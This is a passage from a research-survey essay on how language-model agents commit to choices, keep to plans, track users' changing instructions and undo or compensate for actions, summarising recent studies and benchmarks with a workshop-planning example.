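An agent may settle early even when it can change its mind without penalty. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had an agent pass simple sums to one of two peers for 50 rounds. The agent didn't know that one peer was right 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. Before each choice it saw how often it had tried each peer and how often each had been right. Its instructions also included a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

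Choi and colleagues ran this 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. All three models tended to pick one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it to the end, and in many runs it was the worse peer. GPT-5 experimented somewhat more but also often settled too soon.

A little bad luck is enough to cause this. Suppose an agent tries each peer once and from then on picks the one with the higher success rate. There is a 20 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the better peer fails its first sum and the worse one succeeds. The better peer's success rate is then zero and the worse peer's will always be above zero, so the agent never tries the better peer again. In those runs, it gets about five fewer correct answers over the remaining 48 rounds than it would have by choosing the better peer.

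A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) avoids this by giving a bonus to peers that the agent has rarely tried. It picks the peer with the highest value of

success rate + √(ln t ÷ n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often the agent has tried that peer. After ten rounds, a peer with no successes in one try scores 0 + 1.52, while a peer with five successes in nine tries scores 0.56 + 0.51 = 1.07. The agent therefore gives the neglected peer another chance. The bonus shrinks as n grows, so the agent experiments less as it learns more.

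Choi and colleagues then tested whether Qwen2.5-7B could use this method when one peer was right 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. They counted a run as locked in on the worse peer if the agent chose that peer in most of the last ten rounds.

| What the agent received | Locked in on the worse peer |
|---|---|
| The usual instructions | 50% |
| The UCB formula | 23.3% |
| UCB scores from a calculator | 0% |

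An agent that chose between two peers by coin toss and never switched would also end up with the worse peer half the time. The formula helped, but the small model couldn't apply it reliably by itself.

In a larger experiment with four different models, GPT-5 consulted the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. On HotpotQA questions where a different peer held the useful documents each time, agents did worse choosing peers themselves than they would have choosing at random.

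The agents in these experiments had no deposit to lose and could switch at any time, but they didn't collect the information that would have made the option to switch valuable. Delay would not have helped, because an agent learns about a peer only by trying it. The workshop agent makes the same mistake if it gets a good quote from one venue's website and never checks another.

### Losing hold of a plan

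Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, studied an agent that seemed to commit too little. It played puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, in which the player has to discover the rules. Program code stored the agent's plan outside the language model and supplied it during play. When Arjmandi removed this store, the rate at which the agent abandoned its plan, meaning it neither took the planned action nor aimed at the plan's target, rose from 0 to 100 per cent.

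This is dramatic but thin evidence. Arjmandi made only three runs without the store, all on one game, and could calculate the rate for only two. None of the project's 52 runs completed a level, so the experiment can't show whether following the plan was useful. Arjmandi also uses "abandoned" in an unusual sense. With the store removed, the code still worked out which plan the full system would have followed, but didn't show it to the model. The result shows that the model didn't arrive at the same plan unaided, which is different from dropping a plan it had been following.

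Larger studies support the idea that agents need help keeping to a plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) report on 21,120 runs of a programming agent with four models. Periodically reminding the agent of its plan reduced departures from it and could improve success. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), an agent first chose a type of plan, and a program built for that type then controlled how the agent carried it out. This agent succeeded on 92 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 48 per cent for an agent that wrote a plan and then worked step by step. The gain on a set of programming tasks was smaller, from 36 to 44 per cent.

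The newest models stray from the task less. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents planned and built browser games in runs that often took about a thousand model calls. Their context was compacted several times during these runs, which could have removed important details. Another language model reviewed samples of the work by GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, and judged that 96 to 100 per cent of it still served the task.

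Departing from a plan is a failure only if the reasons for the plan still hold. On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan in all the sampled work from the first half of a run and in 91.4 per cent of that from the last quarter. Nearly all the departures were useful, and most were for features approved after the agent wrote the plan.

### Why one setting can't cure both failures

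Making an agent more flexible when it settles too early doesn't give it better evidence, and making it less flexible when it loses its plan doesn't restore the lost record.

Suppose an agent chooses between two plans, and its first choice is right 60 per cent of the time. It can switch once, halfway through. Checking the evidence would expose 80 per cent of wrong choices but also reject 10 per cent of right ones.

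| How the agent behaves | Ends with the right plan |
|---|---|
| Never switches | 60% |
| Switches half the time, without checking | 50% |
| Always switches, without checking | 40% |
| Checks, and switches if the check rejects its plan | 86% |
| Does the same, but a fifth of the time loses its record and has to choose afresh | 81% |

Without the check, the agent never gets above 60 per cent, however flexible it is. The agent in the last row reconsiders well but sometimes loses the resulting plan, so making it more stubborn wouldn't help.

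The experiments fit this account, although none varied a single setting in one agent and measured both failures. Choi and colleagues' agents needed a reason to test the neglected peer, and Wang and colleagues' agents needed to see where a step led. Reminders of a plan help with a different problem, and how much they help depends on the plan's quality. Liu and colleagues found that performance was worse with a poor plan than with no plan.

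The closest thing to a single setting for how firmly an agent holds its commitments is how much of its own history it can read. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested a model that saw only its most recent turns. The model made fewer errors because it read fewer of its old ones, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on anything further back. With so short a history, an agent organising a workshop would soon forget why it chose Lisbon. A longer history would preserve the reason, but also the old mistakes and any instructions the director has since withdrawn.

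An agent can partly avoid this trade-off by recording its reasons separately, which lets it discard most of its old searches. An entry might read "Chose Lisbon because it had the cheapest flights. Reconsider if most speakers live elsewhere." This would keep the agent from forgetting the choice, but the agent would still have to find out where the speakers live.

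## What happens when instructions change midway

An agent's history contains everything the user has asked for, including requests that no longer apply. If the user drops a requirement at step 20 and the agent still follows it at step 35, the agent is acting on stale intent, which is any part of a request that still shapes the work after the user has replaced or withdrawn it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to measure how well language models handle requests that grow or change during a task.

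### Additions, revisions and retractions

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, sort changes into three kinds. An addition supplies a new requirement or a missing detail, a revision corrects a mistake in the request, and a retraction removes a requirement. Suppose the workshop agent has paid the deposit on a hall in Lisbon, and six speakers have accepted.

| Change | The director's message | What happens to earlier work |
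|---|---|---|
| Addition | "We also want to stream the talks." | The agent keeps the hall if its internet connection is fast enough |
| Revision | "Vienna, please, instead of Lisbon." | The agent replaces the city and redoes whatever depended on it |
| Retraction | "The hall doesn't need a garden after all." | The agent can keep the hall, or look again at halls it rejected for having no garden |

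A retraction is easy to handle if it only removes a restriction. If the director no longer requires a garden, for example, a hall with one still meets the remaining requirements. It is harder to handle when the director withdraws something the agent was supposed to do, such as inviting a certain speaker, because the agent may already have done it.

Zou and colleagues built a test called InterruptBench from 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. For each task, a language model wrote a first request that was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive, and a later message that corrected it. The researchers checked by hand that the agent needed each message to get the right answer. They tested six models by running the agent on the first request alone, replaying that run up to a set point (usually 60 per cent of the way through), inserting the later message, and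 letting the agent carry on.

They also counted how often an agent that never got the message met the final request anyway. For Claude Opus 4.5, their counts give these success rates:

| Change | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% |
| Revision | 2% | 54% |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% |

The kind of change greatly affected how often the agent succeeded if it never got the message, but hardly mattered once it had the message. An agent that obeys an unnecessary restriction sometimes finds the right answer anyway, but one that searches for the wrong product or date almost never does. Retractions also cut the average run from 20.2 actions to 12.1.

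An agent can also read a message and fail to act on it fully. In one map task, an agent had to compare walking and driving times to a university. It had already entered a starting point in the centre of Pittsburgh when the user asked it to start from a place called Randyland instead. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported the times for that route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and recalculated the route before answering.

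### Requests that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), the first large study of this area, split complete requests into pieces and revealed at most one piece per message, so the user added information but never changed their mind. In one example, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, so a model that answers at this point will say three hours. The next message adds that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which makes the right answer five hours.

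All 15 models did worse when the request came in pieces, with an average drop of 39 per cent. They tended to answer before they had the information they needed, and then relied too much on that answer. The user hadn't withdrawn anything, so only the models' own guesses were out of date. Repeating the request helped somewhat. GPT-4o scored 93 per cent when it got the whole request at once, 59 per cent when it got the pieces one at a time, and 77 per cent when it got the pieces and the user restated everything at the end.

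Recent coding agents seem to show the opposite. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 61 programming tasks, given either as one full specification or in stages. On average, the models completed 40.3 per cent of the tasks with the full specification and 51.6 per cent in stages. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, rose from 59.0 to 68.9 per cent.

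The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer, but adding a feature leaves most of a program unchanged. Laban and Hayashi found no clear drop in a translation task either, where each message only added more sentences to translate. The agents working in stages also had more sessions to improve the program. So an overseer may lose little by adding requirements gradually if each one builds on finished work.

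But even additions can damage earlier work. In Feng and colleagues' tests, 11.4 per cent of requirements that had been working failed a later check after the agent added something else. When a stage failed its checks and the user reported the problem, agents got the whole stage working within two more attempts only 15.4 per cent of the time.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) added changes of mind. Its simulated user could reveal a detail, revise one, or switch to a related task that kept some of the details, such as going from finding a restaurant to making a reservation. The table shows how GPT 5.5 did on school maths problems when each kind of change happened twice.

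| Conversation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Whole problem in one message | 99.0% |
| Details revealed gradually | 96.0% |
| Details revised | 97.0% |
| Task switched | 87.5% |
| All three | 80.5% |

Revising a detail did little harm. Switching tasks was harder, because the model had to work out which old details still applied. When Tack and colleagues asked an earlier model, GPT 5.1, what the user currently wanted, it was right 96 per cent of the time after two revisions but 82 per cent after two switches. The director's message about Vienna revises a single detail, so a recent model will probably understand it. The agent must still find everything in its earlier work that assumed Lisbon.

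### Whether a late change does more harm

In Gulati and colleagues' experiments, information that arrived late in a run helped little. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, found a similar effect within a single stretch of reasoning. Partway through maths and programming problems, they interrupted models with a correction, such as that scores start at 1 instead of 0. Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent when the correction came late.

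Many of these errors came from what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model questions the correction and goes back to the original problem. They tried adding a few sentences after the correction, written in the model's own voice, saying that it had verified that the update came from the user. This solved the problem on easier maths but only partly solved it on hard maths and programming. With the added sentences, continuing from the interruption usually took less computation than starting again.

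The results from InterruptBench are more mixed:

| When the message arrived | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the way through | 47% | 47% | 32% |
| 40% | 56% | 44% | 33% |
| 60% | 55% | 41% | 27% |
| 80% | 57% | 42% | 28% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did better when the message came later, completing sixteen more of the 165 tasks with the latest message than with the earliest. Sonnet completed eight fewer and Qwen3 six fewer. Zou and colleagues think that stronger models reuse the work they have already done and repair only the part that is wrong, while weaker ones hold on to old assumptions. There is little evidence for the claim about weaker models, because the drops for Sonnet and Qwen3 could be chance. The published figures for the other three models don't help, because some of them are copies of another model's results.

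The messages in InterruptBench add information and never invalidate the agent's progress. An agent that has found the right page in a shop can still use that page after it learns which month the user meant, because few of its past actions depend on the month. The result for Opus shows that a strong model can use late information when its earlier work is still usable. It doesn't show that the workshop agent could move to Vienna without much loss at step 30, when most of its actions depend on Lisbon. *Revisable by Design* (2026) warns that a revision can require an outcome the agent can no longer reach, which leads to compensation, wasted work or failure.

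Late changes hurt the strongest models of late 2026 in a test where a change could invalidate earlier work. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) stopped coding agents partway through a task, saved their state, and continued from it twice, once undisturbed and once with a change to something relevant, such as the code, a tool or the user's goal. They did this at nine points in each of 120 scenarios, with 17 systems.

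| System | Success without a change | Success after a change | Late changes compared with early ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | −20.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% | −15.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% | −11.9 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20.5% | 8.0% | +2.2 points |

The last column compares the last three points with the first three, and counts cases in which the agent succeeded both with and without the change. Agents that finished before the change arrived also got credit, which should have raised scores for late changes, but the best systems still did much worse with them. Scores for Kimi K2.6 and other weak systems could not fall much, because these systems rarely succeeded no matter when the change came.

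These figures overstate how badly agents handle new instructions. Only one of the twelve kinds of change revises the user's goal, and most alter the software around the agent. Marking is also stricter after a change, because the agent must preserve other people's work and recheck its evidence. In one case, a colleague added a feature while GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a fault. The agent used the feature, then removed it. The program still passed all 39 original tests, but the agent failed the scenario.

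The two tests used different tasks, models and scoring, so they can only be compared loosely. But the results are consistent with the idea that a late change is harmful mainly when a lot of earlier work depends on what changed.

### Planting requests that the user will withdraw

If an agent fails after a change of mind, stale intent may not be the cause. The task may simply be too hard for it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, designed a test called IntentFlux to make stale intent matter to the result. It treats the user's request as a set of goals, G, which the user can edit in three ways:

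- adding a goal g, which makes the set G ∪ {g}
- deleting a goal g, which leaves G without g
- replacing g with g′, which removes g and adds g′

Zhang, Cao and colleagues started with existing tasks that had a grading method, so they knew the final goals in advance. They then worked backwards and added two kinds of outdated information. A variant is a plausible value that the user later replaces, such as a different programming language. A decoy is a plausible requirement that the user later withdraws. They kept a decoy only if obeying it would make the agent fail.

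Another language model played the user and worked the edits into a natural conversation. At the end it asked for the final answer without repeating the request. Eight models each did 125 tasks, including programming, maths, database queries and summaries. The table gives the share of tasks that earned full credit for each of four models.

| Model | Final request in one message | Light revision | Medium | Heavy |
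|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 34.4% | 24.0% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 44.8% | 31.2% | 19.2% |

Under heavy revision in IntentFlux, all eight models lost between 34 and 45 percentage points, a much larger drop than two revisions caused in Tack and colleagues' maths problems. The tasks differ, and IntentFlux also makes many more changes and mixes replacements with withdrawals.

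More changes also make a conversation longer, and length alone might confuse a model. To test this, Zhang, Cao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the final request in the first message, followed by messages saying that nothing had changed. These conversations had as many turns as the ones with changes. On a scale from 0 to 1 that includes partial credit, the model averaged 0.778 when the request came in a single message, 0.734 when extra messages said nothing had changed, and 0.469 when the request changed. So extra turns account for only about a seventh of the drop in score.

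Maths was an exception, with the model scoring 0.667 in both kinds of long conversation, against 0.952 with a single message. Zhang, Cao and colleagues attribute the failures in the unchanging conversations to the model committing too early, which Laban and Hayashi had also seen.

Agents usually failed in some way other than openly obeying a withdrawn request. When the user deleted a goal, the agent often correctly left it out of its answer but got something else wrong. When the user replaced a value, a common error in tasks that used software tools was to put the new value in the wrong place. For example, if the director moved the dinner to eight o'clock, the workshop agent would make this mistake by changing the start of the talks to eight.

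### Why a summary doesn't solve the problem

Agents on long tasks often summarise their history to save space, which might also clear out old requests. Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested two existing systems on conversations with medium revision: Deep Agents, which keeps a running summary, and OpenHarness, which compacts the history in two stages.

| What the model worked from | Average score |
|---|---|
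| The conversation, with a running summary | 0.354 |
| The full conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation, compacted in two stages | 0.392 |
| The conversation and StateForge's record of current requirements | 0.467 |
| The conversation and a perfect list of current requirements | 0.549 |
| The final request alone | 0.778 |

The running summary did no better than the full conversation, and compaction did only slightly better. A summary can keep both the old and new values, so the model still has to work out which applies while solving the task.

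A summary can also keep conclusions the agent drew from a request the user has since withdrawn. Suppose the director says a film crew will record the workshop. The agent concludes the hall needs a goods lift, rules out every hall without one, and shortlists two. Then the director writes that the crew isn't coming. A summary might leave out the crew but keep "hall must have a goods lift" and the shortlist. Neither looks wrong, and nothing in the summary connects them to the crew, so the agent will probably choose one of the two halls even if a better one has only stairs.

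To avoid this, the agent has to know what each conclusion rests on:

| Entry | Rests on | After the film crew cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Room for sixty guests | The director's request | Stays |
| A film crew will record the talks | The director's request | Goes |
| The hall needs a goods lift | The film crew | Goes |
| Two halls on the shortlist | The number of guests and the lift | The agent draws up a new list |

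The causal links in a partial-order plan do the same job.

### Recording what the user still wants

StateForge, built by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, keeps a record of this kind. After each message from the user, a language model called the tracker updates a list of active requirements. The list separates what the user said from what the agent concluded. If the user deletes or replaces a requirement, the tracker also removes the conclusions that rested on it. The agent then receives the list just before the user's latest message, while the whole conversation stays in its context. A final check makes sure the answer is in the right format.

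StateForge raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467, recovering about a quarter of the loss relative to giving the model the final request alone. A perfect list of what the user wanted would have recovered about 44 per cent, so the tracker's mistakes matter. The rest of the loss remained even with a correct list, while the model was still reading the old conversation as well.

Recording dependencies may not be why StateForge works. In a separate run, Zhang, Cao and colleagues compared it with a plain recap of the conversation that used as many model calls and as much text. The recap scored 0.441 and StateForge scored 0.428, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a recap that restates the request may be enough on tasks like these. Tracking conclusions might help more on longer tasks, where an agent draws many of them, but nobody has shown this yet.

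Other experiments also support restating the request. In a simulation of deliveries, travel bookings and similar services, changing the request lowered the agent's average score from 0.697 to 0.594. When the user restated the final request at the end, the score was 0.720. The share of fully completed tasks was 19 per cent in all three cases, so the loss and recovery were in partly completed work. In Tack and colleagues' tests, restating the current request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score on database queries from 65 to 75 per cent after the user had switched tasks. Its score with a single message was 80 per cent.

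A more drastic remedy is to delete the conversation from before the change. Huang, Li and colleagues tested three measures on five coding systems, adding them one at a time: telling the agent that something had changed, giving it a fresh view of the current state, and removing the earlier conversation. Together these raised success rates by 6 to 9 percentage points, and removing the conversation contributed the most in four of the five systems, but no system's success rate exceeded 18 per cent. Removing the conversation also removes the agent's reasons for its earlier decisions, unless it has recorded them separately.

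The old version of a task can also keep running after the user has changed it. When the director's message about Vienna arrives, the agent may already have a batch of emails about Lisbon waiting to go out. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RETIRE that handles this problem on the computers that run the model. When a task changes, RETIRE first revokes the old version's permission to publish, then works out how much of the completed computation the new version can use. In a replay of recorded interruptions to coding agents, no obsolete output got through. The workshop agent should likewise hold back the emails as soon as it reads the message and then decide which ones to rewrite, because it can't recall emails it has already sent.

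### Training agents to keep track

Instead of adding a tracker, developers could train the agent itself to notice which information is current. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested models that had to keep their own notes. Each model read one conversation at a time and rewrote up to 300 characters of notes after each. It then used only the notes to answer a question about a fact that had changed. GPT-5.4 was right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent when it could read everything.

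Giving an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, more space for notes didn't help. Its accuracy fell from 68 to 28 per cent when the number of conversations grew from about 2 to about 48, and stayed at 28 per cent when Patel allowed 24 times as much space. This part of the study used only 25 questions, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Patel then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on invented conversations and rewarded it for answering with the current value. On real conversations it hadn't seen, its correct answers rose from 7 to 13 out of 78. This result comes from one training run, and the model was still wrong five times out of six.

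Zhang, Cao and colleagues got larger gains with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one. They trained a tracker with 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The tracker wrote its own records and learned from the stronger model's corrections. They didn't change the agent that used the records. The average score rose from 0.266 to 0.445, close to the 0.428 they got with a tracker of 122 billion parameters. Keeping track of what the user wants therefore doesn't seem to need a model as large as the one doing the task.

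The researchers also trained a 35-billion-parameter model to work without a tracker, using examples in which a teacher model updated the list of requirements as part of its reasoning. The trained model's score on conversations with changing requirements rose from 0.296 to 0.461. Its score when the whole request came in one message fell from 0.745 to 0.718, so the training may have made it slightly worse at tasks where nothing changes.

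## What can be undone, and at what cost

An agent may know exactly what the director now wants but be unable to deliver it, because how far it can change course depends on what it has already done and whether anyone can reverse the effects.

### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* distinguishes an agent's changes to its own context from its changes to the outside world. The agent can always cut its context back to an earlier point, but it can often restore the world only in part. The paper sorts actions into four classes by their effect on the world.

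| Class | What the agent can do afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing needs undoing | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Undo the action exactly | Creating a file, which it can delete |
| Compensable | Reach a state that is acceptable under the new request, but not the original state | Booking a ticket, which it can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | Nothing, or nothing at a reasonable cost | Deleting the only copy of some data |

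The paper's name for the first class, "idempotent", is misleading. Doing an idempotent action twice has the same effect as doing it once, so switching on a light is idempotent even though it changes the room.

How far an agent can undo its actions limits how easily it can change course. An agent that has taken only actions from the first two classes can adapt to almost any new request with little difficulty. Each compensable or irreversible action makes some outcomes harder to reach or impossible.

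### The price of moving to Vienna

Moving the workshop after step 30 takes thirty extra steps and loses €5,100 on the deposit and tickets. If each extra step costs €2 in computing and staff checks, and the institute repays ten guests €150 each for fares to Lisbon they bought themselves, the move costs €6,660 in total.

| What the agent has done | Class | Extra steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed venues | No effect | 1 | €2 |
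| Collected four quotes | No effect | 4 | €8 |
| Placed a free hold | Reversible | 1 | €2 |
| Signed the contract and paid the deposit | Compensable | 3 | €3,006 |
| Invited speakers, of whom six accepted | Compensable | 6 | €12 |
| Drafted the programme | Reversible | 0 | €0 |
| Bought six tickets | Compensable | 12 | €2,124 |
| Reserved hotel rooms | Reversible | 2 | €4 |
| Announced the workshop | Compensable | 1 | €1,502 |
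| **Total** | | **30** | **€6,660** |

The total leaves out the new hall and tickets, which the institute would have had to pay for in Vienna anyway. The same change would cost €2 if made after step 5, because the agent would only have to make a new list of venues.

Eight of the 24 actions that depend on the city account for 99 per cent of the cost: the deposit, the six tickets and the announcement.

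Whether an action is compensable or irreversible depends on what the director will accept. The venue keeps the deposit regardless of the budget, but if the institute has €8,000 to spare, it can absorb the loss and hold the workshop in Vienna. If it has only €5,000 to spare, it can't afford any plan for Vienna, so the loss rules out what the director wants.

### What the theory proves

The central proposition in *Revisable by Design* is that when a new request conflicts with an action the agent has taken, what the agent can do depends on the type of action. If the action had no effect, the agent has nothing to undo. If it is reversible, undoing it usually costs little. If it is compensable, compensating for it always has some cost. If it is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new request.

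These claims come almost directly from the definitions, so the proof adds little. One of them doesn't follow, because the proof relies on compensation always costing something "by definition", and the definition doesn't mention cost. The proposition is still a useful reminder that a better model can't recover a deposit. Developers can help by giving the agent tools with a way to cancel, or by having it leave irreversible steps until later.

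A corollary implies that if a quarter of an agent's tools are compensable or irreversible, at least a quarter of its actions will cause unavoidable losses. This doesn't follow, because an agent with one payment tool and three search tools might search 29 times and pay once. Even the payment causes a loss only if the new request conflicts with it.

According to the last result, the agent should return to the point just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, undoing everything after it. The proof shows that no other point costs less, provided that undoing more steps never costs less than undoing fewer. But it covers only plans that discard everything after some point. In the workshop example, an agent following the rule would discard the draft programme along with the contract, although the talks don't depend on the city. An agent with a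 record of which steps depend on which could keep the programme.

The paper also reports an experiment in which DeepSeek-V3 carried out simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event. Right after the agent's first compensable action, the user made a request that contradicted it. A language model then graded the results.

| How the agent responded | Quality (1 to 5) | Finished actions discarded | Tokens used |
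|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,000 |
| Went back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 137,000 |
| Undid everything and started again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 117,000 |
| Read the new request but undid nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignored the new request | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Going back to the earliest conflict gave about the same quality as starting over and kept much more of the work, but it used more tokens. The timing favoured going back because the conflicting action was always the latest one, so the agent had almost nothing else to discard. With Claude Haiku 4.5, an agent that went back scored 2.07, no better than one that ignored the request (2.08).

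The results give the thesis some support. When every tool was harmless or exactly reversible, the agent that backtracked scored only 0.19 points below the one that knew the final request from the start. With other mixes of tools, the gap was between 0.44 and 0.77, although it didn't grow steadily as the share of reversible tools fell.

### Reversible within a budget

It isn't much use to know that an agent can reverse an action if the reversal costs more than anyone would pay. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, therefore define reversibility within a budget, k. Because an action may turn out in several ways, they give two versions:

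- An action is weakly reversible within k if, after every possible outcome, the agent has some route back that costs at most k when all goes well.
- It is strongly reversible within k if the agent has a way of acting that guarantees its return, and even the most expensive route costs at most k.

In one example, an agent shops online. Each action costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart can fail if the item sells out. In either case, the agent can get back to where it was with one action, by removing the item if it was added or searching again if it wasn't. Adding an item is therefore strongly reversible within a budget of 1.

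Placing an order is harder to reverse. If the shop hasn't shipped the item, the agent can cancel, search and add it to the cart again, at a total cost of 3. If the shop has shipped it, the agent must return it first, for a total of 12. The order is therefore weakly reversible within 12. It isn't strongly reversible within any budget, because the item may be sold out each time the agent tries to put it back in the cart, and each new attempt costs another 2. If every attempt has an even chance of working, the cost of undoing a shipped order averages 14 but has no upper limit.

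Whether some actions can be undone depends on what happens after them. Suppose the workshop agent asks a speaker to keep a date free. A second message releases her if she has done nothing about it yet, but it can't restore another invitation she has already turned down. When it first writes to her, the agent doesn't know which will happen, so it shouldn't count on being able to undo the request.

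Canonaco and colleagues tested their method on 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. They found that 900 were weakly reversible and 158 were irreversible, but they couldn't classify the other 813. Of the 900, they could put an upper limit on the cost of reversing 383. For another 506, the agent would eventually reverse the action, but they found no upper limit on the cost. One problem domain supplied 504 of those 506, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

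An agent that commits early because a choice is easy to undo needs the strong kind of guarantee. The free hold on a venue nearly provides it, because the agent can release the hold in one step for €2, but only until it expires.

### Going back to a checkpoint

For some work, an agent can save its state and return to it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and workspace files before each decision. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The system restores the context and files together, then adds the note to the context.

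In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some files, including six that were damaged on purpose. A wrong setting made its cataloguing program overwrite the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that carried on made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that could rewind went back to just before it ran the program. It recovered the originals, kept its repairs to the library and finished the task.

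Zhuang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks, both with the full system and with parts of it removed.

| What the system restored | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the agent carried on | 62.2% |
| Context and files, with a note | 87.8% |
| Context only, with a note | 43.9% |
| Files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| Context and files, without a note | 51.2% |

Restoring only the context was worse than restoring nothing, probably because the agent's record no longer matched its files. In another test, the agent continued each of 50 failed runs twice. It completed 30 per cent of them when it could rewind and 8 per cent when it could not.

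After each attempt in the test, the agent learned which requirement it had failed first. An agent organising a workshop rarely gets such clear feedback, so it may not notice that it should go back. AgentRewind also restores only files, so it can't undo a network request or a change made through an outside service.

Restoring a checkpoint can create new errors. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that finds a meeting time, sends invitations, and then learns that the calendar it used was out of date. It can go back and search again, but the invitations still show the old time. DART allows a partial rollback only if no completed later step depends on the result and the rollback doesn't go back past an effect that the tool's rules protect. Otherwise, it reruns the whole task. Yang and colleagues call a full rerun safe, but in this example the first invitations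 stay in people's calendars unless the assistant cancels them.

Someone else may also have changed a file since the checkpoint. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested cases where a colleague edited a file after an agent did. Restoring the old file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A program that compared the versions could remove the agent's edit and keep the colleague's if they were in separate paragraphs. If both had changed the same line, the program left the file unchanged.

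### Compensating for an action

An agent can cancel a flight booking, but it can't reverse one by restoring a saved copy. In 1987, database researchers described a method for such cases called a saga, which splits a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action, such as a cancellation. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the finished steps in reverse order.

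Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, developed a similar method for language-model agents. Their system records every tool call and looks up the action that undoes it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Suppose the agent has booked a flight and a hotel but can't hire a car. The system tries again, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If that fails too, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. On complex problems, RAC took less time and used fewer tokens than having a language model plan the recovery.

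If the system can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, but it could be dangerous. A tool that sends email, for example, may lack a compensating action because nobody can unsend an email.

Compensation also leaves more effects behind than restoration does. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) points out that other services can see an action's effects until the compensation runs. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a compensating action needs its own permission and can itself fail. It may also miss consequences, since deleting a record doesn't take back a message someone has already received.

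An agent has to know what it did before it can compensate. Suppose it pays the €3,000 deposit, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error and pays again, so the institute has paid €6,000. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on faults of this kind. The models completed 84 per cent of trials when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered in 47 per cent of the trials they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an action in 53 per cent of trials.

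A server can prevent duplicate actions if each request carries a unique key that identifies repeats. On the three tasks where the server supported such keys, agents that used them always recovered without duplicating anything. Without a key, the agent may do better to wait or check the account before paying again. When Zhu and colleagues gave two models a planning program's advice on such choices, the models reached a confirmed finish in 30 of 58 trials, compared with 9 when they had only the evidence.

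Few systems for long-running agents seem to deal with any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back.

### Labelling tools in advance

Waghmare and Sufi propose labelling each tool with a reversibility class, so that software can check it before the agent acts. They use the four classes above plus one for effects that are hard to reverse, for example because the agent would need another person's help. An action counts as exactly restorable only if it meets three conditions:

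- Someone has a full record of the earlier state.
- The agent already has the authority to write that state back.
- No outsider has seen the change, received it or acted on it.

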